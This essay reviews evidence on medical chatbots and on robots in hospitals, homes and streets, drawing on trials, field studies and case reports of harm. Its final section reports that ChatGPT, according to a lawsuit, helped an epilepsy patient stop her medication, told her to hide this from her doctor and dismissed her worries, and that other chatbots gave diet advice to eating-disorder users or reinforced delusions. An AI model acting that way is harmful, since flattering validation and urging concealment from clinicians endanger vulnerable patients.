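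Chatbots also ask too little about people's states of mind. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested how well five language models interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. GPT-5.5 scored 85 out of 100 for covering the patient's main complaint but 56 for covering mental status, the part of the examination that deals with mood, thinking, perception and, usually, thoughts of suicide. The other four models scored between 10 and 23 on mental status, so they were likely to learn why a patient had come but miss any thoughts of suicide.

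### Misjudging how serious it is

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the same service performs triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses.

The abstract, reproduced by Medical Brief, reports that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It gave the same advice for impending respiratory failure, but it recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. Digital Health reports that it also recommended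 overly urgent care in 64.8 per cent of low-risk cases.

Some reports of the study present these figures confusingly. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes the system as most prone to error in non-urgent cases (35 per cent) and emergencies (48 per cent), which makes the numbers look like error rates. They are almost certainly the shares of cases it got right, since 52 and 48 add up to 100, as do 64.8 and 35.2.

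In some versions of a case, the patient's family or friends played the symptoms down. In borderline cases, this made the advice more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the chance of a change were otherwise 10 per cent, it would rise to 57 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from 29 to 80 per cent.

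A relative's remark that "it's probably nothing" shows what the relative thinks, but it is evidence about the patient's condition only if the relative has looked closely and knows what to look for. Du and colleagues found that a brother's opinion about the capital of France mostly didn't change models' answers, but the models already had solid information on that question. In a borderline medical case, someone else's confidence can influence the answer more. Some influence is reasonable, because a husband may know that his wife has had the same pain every spring. A careful assistant would ask him why he isn't worried.

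Most of the missed emergencies have less to do with working out what a patient believes or wants. A clinician had written each case given to ChatGPT Health, so no patient had left out details because they were embarrassing or seemed irrelevant. Ranji asks whether the system's training had covered uncommon but dangerous conditions well enough. He also notes that the advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which people at home often don't have.

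The 52 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for the public's emergencies. The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so one misjudged case can count as up to 16 failures. The researchers also chose the cases to stress the system rather than to match what users typically ask.

### Giving the chatbot to people

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help members of the public make medical decisions. The 1,298 online participants were selected to represent the adult population of the United Kingdom (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for the trial. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to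 say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used search engines. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3 per cent, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2 per cent. Neither result was better than the control group's. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users identified the condition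 less often than people who used a search engine, who were right more than 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information bit by bit. Many participants didn't know which details the model needed. The models sometimes gave misleading answers, and they often mixed good and bad suggestions that people couldn't tell apart. According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice, including some who had received a correct diagnosis.

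In two of the conversations, people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate medical help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

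The participants in the trial were healthy people acting out a script, so real patients might do better or worse than they did. Someone with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly and doesn't have to remember it from a page. But she may be in too much pain to type much, or too frightened to mention the symptom that worries her most.

### Separating the causes

The "terrible headache" conversation could have gone wrong for any of three reasons. The user didn't mention that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o treated the description as complete without asking how quickly the pain had come on, which means it misjudged what the user would know to mention. Its medical advice was also poor for the symptoms the user did report, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent attention however it began.

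The user and the chatbot may each have relied on the other to notice that information was missing. People are used to doctors who ask about anything important, so a user may assume that a chatbot with no further questions has enough information. This is a false belief about the machine, like a patient's assumption that a delivery robot has noticed her pain. The chatbot could correct this belief by saying what it still doesn't know.

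The models' scores without a person roughly show how much each cause contributed. Given the full scenario, the models failed to identify a relevant condition only 5 per cent of the time. Adding a person raised that failure rate by about 60 percentage points, so nearly all of the failures on that task came from the conversation. The models chose the wrong course of action in almost 44 per cent of cases even with the full scenario, and adding a person raised that rate by only another 12 points.

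Choosing the right action matters more for a patient's safety than identifying the condition, but most commentary on the trial has focused on the sharp drop in correct diagnoses. Someone who mistakes a bleed for meningitis and calls an ambulance has still done the right thing. Communication problems accounted for less of the failure in choosing an action than in diagnosis. Even with perfect communication, more than four in ten decisions about what to do would have been wrong.

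The 60 points combine the effects of details that users left out, questions that the models never asked, and good advice that people rejected. The published figures don't allow a further breakdown. The 30 conversations show that such failures occurred, but they are too few to establish how common each was. Researchers could learn more by showing doctors the users' opening messages and recording which questions the doctors would ask. To measure how often users reject good advice, they could give every user the same correct advice and count how many follow it.

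The scripted tests isolate the causes better, but they leave out most of what happens in a consultation. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the user states her belief in full, so a failure to acknowledge it must come from the model. Chen and colleagues first checked that the models knew the drug names, which rules out ignorance of the medical facts. ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies are mainly medical errors, while the change in its advice after a relative's remark shows how another person's opinion affects its output. None of these tests measures whether a person would have followed the advice.

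### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test a medical chatbot by having another language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues found that these simulated conversations did not predict how the real people in their study would do.

A simulated patient usually works from a case written by someone who knew which details mattered. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely and leave out important details unless asked. Earlier simulators could vary a patient's personality, language skills, memory and confusion. The paper adds a setting for how specifically the patient describes symptoms, to test whether a chatbot's questions can draw out the missing details.

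Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot needs three facts to recognise an emergency. If simulated patients volunteer each fact with probability 0.95, a chatbot that never asks questions gets all three in 86 per cent of conversations. If real people volunteer each with probability 0.75, it gets all three in 42 per cent. A chatbot that asked about each missing fact and got a correct answer nine times in ten would have all three in 99 per cent of simulated conversations and 93 per cent of real ones. Asking therefore adds about 13 percentage points with simulated patients and about 50 with real people, so a test using only simulated patients would miss most of the benefit.

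Simulations also tend to stop before the user decides what to do. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test system for triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, with simulated users based on real conversations. A language model compares each chatbot's recommendation with the level of urgency set by a clinician. A chatbot that recommends going to hospital immediately passes if the clinician's rating matches, even if a real user would have stayed at home. Bean and colleagues instead scored people's decisions, so advice that nobody followed didn't count as a success.

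Experts can also find a simulated patient convincing even if it doesn't behave like the public. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one clinician rated the simulated patients slightly realistic, four rated them moderately realistic and one rated them very realistic. The simulated patients kept to their scripts almost perfectly, which is useful for a repeatable test, but many real patients forget things and change their story.

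Simulation is still useful for finding faults before they hurt anyone. The developers in *SIM-UT* used it to identify unsafe behaviour, which they then reduced by changing the chatbots' instructions and surrounding software. Failure with a cooperative simulated patient is a good reason not to release a chatbot, but success is much weaker evidence of safety. The paper says that developers need to keep monitoring real conversations after release.

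### Chatbots that ask questions

Doctors learn to fill the gaps in a patient's account by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient. Their diagnosis matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases. The paper argues that most tests of chatbots skip this stage because they begin with a case that someone has already organized. It proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plans, judges urgency sensibly when it is uncertain, and leaves notes that a clinician can use.

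The psychiatric intake study shows that asking a lot of questions isn't enough. Clinicians and a language model conducted 16 interviews with simulated patients and then filled in an evaluation form. Every message from the language model contained a question, as did 91 per cent of the clinicians' messages. Yet the clinicians left half of the form's fields unclear or unaddressed on average, substantially more than the language model did. When the patient hadn't clearly provided the relevant information, the language model was more likely than the clinicians to commit to an answer.

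When a field is left blank, the next clinician knows to ask about it, even if the blank looks like poor work. If the language model records that a patient has no thoughts of self-harm because she gave a vague reply, later clinicians may not ask about it again. In POMDP terms, the language model gathered observations but became certain too quickly. The study was small, and the clinicians may have left some fields blank only because they ran out of time.

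A chatbot can ask thoroughly about symptoms and still neglect the patient's state of mind, as GPT-5.5's uneven coverage in *MentalHospital* shows. Its questions can also be leading. A patient who is anxious to be taken seriously may say yes to "Did it come on suddenly?", whereas "What were you doing when it started?" gives her less idea of the expected answer.

Researchers could test whether asking questions helps real users by repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with two versions of the same model, one that answers immediately and one that must first ask about missing details. A third group could answer a fixed list of questions before seeing any advice. If the fixed list helped users as much as the chatbot's own questions did, the chatbot would not need to estimate what each user had left out.

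### How the older results apply to newer models

Bean and colleagues ran their trial with models that were among the best in late 2024, and Chen and colleagues tested some of the same models, including GPT-4o. Newer models do well on some similar scripted tasks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

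ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8 per cent, against 52 per cent for ChatGPT Health, doesn't necessarily mean it performs better, because the two studies used different cases, and ChatGPT Health's included conditions well beyond breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5's rate is also based on only 50 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent. The gap between the three models shows that one chatbot's result is a poor guide to how another released around the same time will perform.

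Suzgun and colleagues' finding partly holds up. Nguyen and Salim still found the weakness in open-weight models, including the Qwen 3.5 series from 2026, but its size depended heavily on the wording, and a single instruction greatly reduced it. They did not test the leading commercial models. Chen and colleagues' result is best read as a warning about how models behave without suitable instructions, because even GPT-4 refused 94 per cent of the illogical requests once it had both permission and a reminder. Current medical chatbots may already have such instructions, but only a new test could show whether they work.

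Bean and colleagues' figures are out of date as a measure of what chatbots can do, but part of their explanation doesn't depend on the age of the models. GPT-4o and the other models already identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could raise that score by about 5 points at most. The gap with real users is much larger, and to close it newer models would have to get more information out of people and give advice that people understand and follow. Scripted cases cannot test whether they do. Better medical judgement alone could substantially improve the choice of action, which the older models got right only 56.3 per cent of the time by themselves.

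## Field studies of robots in hospitals, homes and streets

Most nurses and pedestrians did not choose the robots that move around them, and they have their own work to do. Field studies record how they respond without a script over weeks or years, after the novelty has worn off.

### One robot on two kinds of ward

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. They used ethnography, which relies on observing and interviewing people where they work. According to the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, they analysed the material by grounded theory, building their explanation from what they had recorded instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

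The robot was Aethon's TUG, a box on wheels that carried drugs between wards, used the lifts by itself and announced its arrival aloud. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a Bakadesuyo blog post reproducing a news account of the research, quotes a post-natal ward worker who called the robot "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff swore at it for announcing itself while she was on the phone, and some of her colleagues kicked it.

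Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients' condition, which shaped the staff's work, goals and use of space. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, summarises the contrast. Oncology staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating theatre, while the robot kept to fixed hours, and the linen stayed where it was if nobody was there to load it. The post-natal unit had fewer emergencies, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. Mutlu and Forlizzi add that traffic and clutter in the medical units' corridors caused breakdowns, and that staff there thought the robot took more effort than it saved.

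Only some of these complaints are about the robot misunderstanding people or norms. It did not recognise that the nurse on the phone wanted to be left alone. Another member of staff said that she stood aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on", so it also missed a norm. Even if the robot had understood everyone perfectly, it would still have got stuck behind a trolley and needed someone to load the linen.

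The interruptions can be unsafe as well as rude. Emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, according to a paper co-written by the roboticist Laurel Riek, and each interruption raises the risk of an error that harms a patient.

The robot did not necessarily need to work out what each nurse was thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse can't safely be interrupted 70 per cent of the time on a medical ward and 10 per cent on a post-natal ward. Announcing a delivery scores −10 if she can't be interrupted and +2 if she can. Waiting silently until she notices always scores −1, for the delay.

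| What the robot does | Medical ward | Post-natal ward |
|---|---|---|
| Announces every delivery at once | −6.4 | +0.8 |
| Always waits silently | −1 | −1 |
| Knows whether she can be interrupted | −0.1 | +1.7 |

A hospital would gain 5.4 of the 6.3 points available on the medical ward by muting the robot there. Knowing more about the individual nurse would add the other 0.9. Some of that information is easy to get. For example, a camera can detect that she is holding a phone to her ear. But a robot that judged her annoyance from her voice would fall under the European ban on emotion recognition at work.

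### Moxi and its critics

Complaints about Moxi, the delivery robot with an arm, partly repeat those from 2008. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, introduced the robot in 2023 and had 14 at the peak. For *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Proof News interviewed nurses at two MultiCare hospitals, Good Samaritan and Tacoma General. Good Samaritan dropped the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General did so in August 2025.

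The nurses complained mainly that Moxi couldn't navigate the hospital. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse, said that it got lost between floors, hesitated in front of lifts and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. She and her colleagues wouldn't trust it with blood samples, because a sample that arrived too late would have to be taken again from a critically ill patient. She said that someone eventually had to walk with it. Nodell (2026) also reports in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* that the robots were "annoying", got in the way and needed an escort between floors. Nodell works for the state's nurses' union, which was campaigning for more staff.

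These failures are mostly physical, but one incident at Tacoma General is closer to Fei and Zhao's argument. A nurse told Proof News that Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner, so she missed her floor and had to ride on until the robot got out. To avoid this by inference, Moxi would have had to infer that she wanted to leave first, perhaps from the button she had pressed, and apply the norm that people make way for one another in lifts. A designer could also have given it a rule never to stand between a person and the door.

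Other objections were unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Both hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending small items between floors, though Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, replies that the robot can carry bulkier loads and make several stops, which tubes can't. Moxi also arrived at Good Samaritan during contract negotiations, when overworked nurses were asking for extra staff to cover their breaks. Ruth Gelbach, a nurse there, took it as a sign that management thought robots, but not nurses, were worth spending money on. Better social reasoning in the robot could not have changed that. Some staff found their own use for Moxi, and one said they mostly used it to send sweets to other floors.

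MultiCare's explanation is that staff made little use of the robots. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* adds that administrators thought the robots made no financial sense. This fits the nurses' account, since a robot costs more per delivery when people avoid it, but a robot that worked well could also have cost too much.

Other deployments have gone better. Robinson's *You've Got Moxi* cites a case study by the robot's maker, Diligent Robotics, which reports that Moxi saved nursing staff at two Illinois hospitals almost 9,500 hours over ten months. The company says one of the two, Edward Hospital, is among the first to receive the second version of the robot, so at least one long-standing customer has stayed.

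The 9,500 hours come to about 31 hours a day across both hospitals. If each delivery spares someone a ten-minute walk, that is nearly 190 deliveries a day. Staff get this time back in ten-minute pieces, and six of those scattered through a shift are less useful to a patient than an hour at the bedside. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that an automated trip doesn't necessarily free a continuous stretch of time for patient care.

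The walks that robots save nurses may also have been useful. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that nurses observe patients as they walk through the building, and may come across one who is in difficulty or short of breath, or whose monitor shows a worrying number.

Moxi's second version has ten times the onboard computing power of the first. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, says it perceives its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster and can move more confidently, whereas the first version often had to move conservatively. This should help with lifts and crowded corridors. It may not resolve the complaint about barging through, because a robot that is better at avoiding collisions may give way to people less often.

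The new version also learns from the whole fleet's experience, and what it learns will depend on what counts as success. If the software scores completed deliveries, the trip on which Moxi trapped the nurse in the lift will count as a success.

For *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) observed, interviewed and shadowed service staff who worked alongside mobile robots at three Danish hospitals. She found unrealistic expectations and extra work for the staff. She mainly recommends organisational changes: deciding who is responsible for the robots, providing suitable infrastructure and employing dedicated support staff. She also recommends adapting interactions to the individual, the only part of her advice that a better model of people's minds might provide.

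### Companions in the home

Unlike a delivery robot, a companion robot has to speak to do its job. ElliQ, a tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics makes for older people, starts conversations itself, for instance to suggest exercise or ask how its owner slept. Each time, it has to judge whether the owner wants to hear from it.

In 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging, which had been giving the robot ElliQ to residents, announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users and more than 30 interactions a day. The office was reporting on its own programme and had no comparison group of similar people without the robot, so its figures can't show how much of the change came from ElliQ. People who disliked the robot may also have dropped out before anyone asked them. A 2024 journal article by Broadbent and colleagues lists the chief executive of ElliQ's maker as a co-author.

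Thirty interactions a day show that people respond to the robot, but they are weaker evidence that people want it to speak. A polite owner may answer every remark while wishing the robot would stop talking. A robot that learned to talk at the times she usually replies would learn when she is awake and in the room, and it could wrongly treat her politeness as a sign of loneliness.

Hyodol, a talking doll that South Korean local authorities give to older people living alone, follows a timetable for much of what it says, such as reminders about medicines and meals. It can also alert a care worker if its sensor detects no movement for a long period. The doll doesn't have to infer what anyone is thinking to follow a timetable, and its reminders will be right on most days. But if a woman takes her eight o'clock tablet at half past seven, the reminder at eight may make her believe she hasn't taken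 it, and she may take a second dose. The doll could prevent most such errors if, before speaking, it could check a pill box that records when she opens it.

In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) studied why people stop using robots at home by placing 70 in households for about six months. Enjoyment and ease of use mattered most at the beginning, but people needed a practical reason to keep using the robot later. The study did not focus on older people, and its robots were much less capable than today's. Still, the result suggests that people will stop using a companion robot that reads their mood perfectly if it does nothing they need.

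### Wheelchair users and delivery robots

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street near the campus. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing still on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. In her CityLab article, *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, she describes being stuck in the road as the traffic light changed and forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The university temporarily suspended testing of the robots.

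The robot hit nobody, but it created a danger by stopping, which is what engineers usually want a robot to do when it is unsure. American accessibility standards have allowed ramps as narrow as 91 centimetres, and a robot 55 centimetres wide on such a ramp leaves 36 centimetres for a wheelchair.

The robot could have inferred the danger only by recognising that she was heading for the ramp, that she had no other easy way off the road and that she expected it to move. It could have worked out the first two largely from the wheelchair and the map. Her expectation matters because a person who believes the robot is about to move will keep coming, and she may be halfway across with the lights changing when she finds out that it isn't. A rule against waiting on ramps would have protected her without any of this reasoning, and it would also have protected someone with a pram whom the robot had failed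 to detect.

Rules like this are harder to write when the person and the robot are both moving. In September 2025 a man in West Hollywood posted a video of a delivery robot that kept getting in the way of his mobility scooter. The robot belonged to Serve Robotics, which bought Moxi's maker four months later. If he steers left to pass and the robot also moves left to make room, they still block each other, even though each made a sensible guess about the other. Two pedestrians settle this with a glance or a gesture. A robot could do something similar by choosing a side early, keeping to it and showing which way it will go, so that he doesn't have to guess. This is close to what Jung recommends.

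### Whether a misread person counts as a hazard

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors* that robot safety has traditionally meant avoiding collisions, tolerating faults and working reliably under predefined conditions. They argue that humanlike robots also raise the question of whether a machine should act at all, and on whose authority.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, addresses some dangers besides collisions. Its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things in the home, among others, and lists mental stress, people's failure to notice a robot and incorrect autonomous decisions as hazards. Under the standard, designers can address incorrect decisions either by making them less likely or by limiting the harm they can do. In the earlier example, handing over the glass but leaving the pills on the shelf would limit the harm.

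The standard therefore covers a robot's misreading of a person if the mistake could injure someone. It does not require designers to list what users might wrongly believe, so a manufacturer could analyse every way a robot's arm might drop a pill bottle and never consider a patient who has forgotten her dose. The standard also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. A revision extends it from personal care robots to service robots in general.

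The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closer to Fei and Zhao's concerns. Its ergonomics clause covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", in words or through gestures and movement, and to communicate planned actions, such as what the machine is going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

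The clause may not cover some of the cases above. "Operators" are the people who run, install, clean, repair or move a machine, so the duty to explain planned actions would cover a nurse who loads a delivery robot, but not obviously a patient in the corridor or a wheelchair user in the street. The clause is also limited to machines whose behaviour evolves, which would probably exclude a robot with fixed announcements like TUG, however rude the staff found it. Its stated purpose is to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it does not require a machine to find out what anyone believes.

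A separate clause on moving parts requires manufacturers to take account of psychological stress where people and machines share a space. It could cover the nurse in the lift, who was neither hurt nor in control of the robot. The regulation's effect will depend largely on how its technical standards define an appropriate response, because manufacturers can't test for politeness without a way to measure it.

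### What nobody compares or reports

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* says that few assistive robots for hospitals have been tested in the field for long periods, and gives a 125-day trial of a robot delivering medicines as one of the exceptions. Some recent studies rely instead on nurses' expectations. *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* reports interviews with nurses in Singapore whose wards had tried robots only on a limited basis, and cautions that their views may change with regular use. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* cites research in which nurses welcomed robots that would lighten their workload.

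Results from one hospital also transfer poorly to another. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* explains that these results depend on the tasks, the layout, the way staff hand items over and the number of robots. The 2008 wards likewise differed in patients, staffing and clutter all at once, so nobody can say how much of the resentment came from the interruptions.

The people who speak up are not a random sample either. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering professor, found 19 Reddit users who claimed direct experience of Moxi, and according to Proof News all 19 felt negatively about it. People content with a delivery robot seldom write about it online. But the nurse who described the incident in the lift would not give her name because she feared retaliation from her employer, and colleagues with the same fear may have said nothing. Of 14 hospitals that Proof News asked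 about Moxi, five confirmed they still used it and the rest did not reply.

Underreporting makes it hard to interpret a record with no injuries. If a robot makes 10,000 trips without a reported injury, and staff report every injury, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If staff report only one injury in ten, the rate could be as high as 30 in 10,000. Near misses and false beliefs are even less likely to be reported. For example, a patient who wrongly thinks a robot has called for help has no reason to report anything until help fails to come.

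A hospital could fill part of this gap cheaply, because it can change a robot's software overnight. For several months, the same robot on the same ward could announce every delivery in some weeks, wait silently in others, and in the remaining weeks speak only when its software estimated that the nurse was free. Observers would count interruptions, late deliveries and medication errors under each setting. Without the silent weeks, the hospital could easily attribute a benefit to the robot's choice of when to talk when it was really due to the robot talking less.

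## Case reports of harm from medical and mental-health chatbots

Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so when one ends badly, investigators can sometimes read what the person asked and what the chatbot replied. There is no similar record when a patient waits for help that she thinks a delivery robot has called. Doctors, journalists and lawyers have published parts of several chatbot conversations that ended badly, but outsiders can seldom read a whole one. Many of the accounts come from families who are suing the company.

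### A substitute for table salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and treated him for psychosis. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) traces his illness to bromide, an ingredient of many sedatives in the early 20th century. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal maximum.

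As the patient recovered, he explained that he had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him, but could only find advice about eating less sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead. After reading in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The man wanted something safe to eat, but ChatGPT may have answered as if he were asking about cleaning products, where bromide can replace chloride. The doctors couldn't confirm this because they had no access to his conversation. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, one of two versions he could have used, its reply included bromide and a note that context mattered. It gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, as the doctors presume a medical professional would have done.

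That question would have been a minor annoyance. Suppose the annoyance counts as 1 point of harm and a poisoning as 1,000. If people answered truthfully and dropped the plan once they heard the danger, asking would be worthwhile whenever more than one person in 1,000 meant to eat the substitute. A fixed warning that bromide is poisonous might have worked just as well, without any estimate of what he wanted.

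The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. His symptoms faded over three weeks as his blood chemistry returned to normal, and he was still well without antipsychotics two weeks after leaving hospital. The evidence about ChatGPT's part is weaker because it rests on his account and on the answer the doctors got when they repeated the question. If he had mentioned his diet, ChatGPT's answer to him was worse than the one the doctors got. If it warned him and he went ahead anyway, the misreading was much smaller. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

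### Weight-loss advice from an eating-disorder charity

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its helpline and directing people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, but AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice, according to Michigan Public (2023).

Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried NEDA's chatbot Tessa. It recommended that she count calories, weigh herself weekly and measure her body fat, according to The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023). BBC News (2023) reported that other users posted screenshots and said the chatbot kept recommending diets even after someone told it about an eating disorder.

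The charity at first dismissed the complaint, then deleted its denial when evidence supported the complaint, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the advice was "against our policies and core beliefs" (The Washington Times, 2023). The charity took its chatbot, Tessa, offline less than a week after announcing it would replace the helpline's staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023).

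Calorie counting is ordinary advice from a fitness app, but it is inappropriate from an eating-disorder charity to someone who has come for help. Tessa treated its users as ordinary dieters, so its advice suited neither their condition nor the norms of the setting. Better inference would not have been the main remedy for users who told Tessa about their illness, because they had already supplied the missing fact. A ban on weight-loss advice would have protected both these users and those who didn't mention their illness.

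These accounts document bad advice but don't identify anyone who became ill because of it. Tessa is also far older than today's chatbots. But the mistake in deploying it could easily happen again. The charity sent people who needed a helpline to a tool designed for prevention, after a software change had altered the tool's responses.

### A patient who wanted to speak clearly

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. Amazon told her in November 2025 that she would lose her job, and she had to find another by mid-February to stay in the United States. She feared that her anti-seizure medicine, lamotrigine, was slowing her thinking and speech in interviews, so in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it.

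IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes* reports that ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision to a 31-year-old woman. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that it then drew up a plan for her to stop a drug she was taking altogether, advised her to hide this from a doctor, and praised her for refusing a blood test. She died on about 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

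She wanted to do well in interviews and thought taking less medicine would help. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT at first recommended supervision but soon began helping her stop the drug. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that he would not have considered lowering the dose of a drug that was working. He might instead have looked for the cause of her slowed speech or written to an employer about it.

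The newspaper also reviewed her conversations and found she had raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times, as Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports. ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional, but often it didn't. When she felt confused, it called this a sign that her brain was returning to its own rhythm. When she wrote that she was a little scared, it told her she had "absolutely no need to worry".

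The man who replaced his salt may have told ChatGPT too little, but Wan told it a great deal. If the published extracts are representative, ChatGPT treated her symptoms as signs of progress early on and then interpreted each new one the same way. A robot can make a similar error if it mistakes a patient's forgetfulness for a wish to take more tablets and then treats every lapse as further evidence of that wish.

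The parents filed the suit on 27 October 2026, and no court had ruled on their allegations when City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* appeared. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that their daughter had used an older model that is no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. A test after her death found far less lamotrigine than a normal treatment level, so stopping the drug plausibly contributed, although people with epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medicine.

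The family's lawyers are asking for a firmer rule more than for better inference. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's published guidelines don't let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but they give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The complaint argues that prescription advice needed the same hard limit. Such a limit could have protected Wan however ChatGPT interpreted her fears, but if OpenAI drew it too broadly, it could also stop a chatbot from telling someone not to take a second dose.

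### Reinforcing a delusion

A chatbot that goes along with whatever a user says is especially risky for someone who is losing touch with reality. In a clinical report, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, San Francisco, described new-onset psychosis in a person using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse. The order of events can also be misleading. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less and talk more, including to a chatbot, so long conversations at night could be an early symptom, a cause, or both.

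Several lawsuits go further and allege that ChatGPT caused the illness. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works claim that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Lawyers in that case argue that ChatGPT intensified his mental health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

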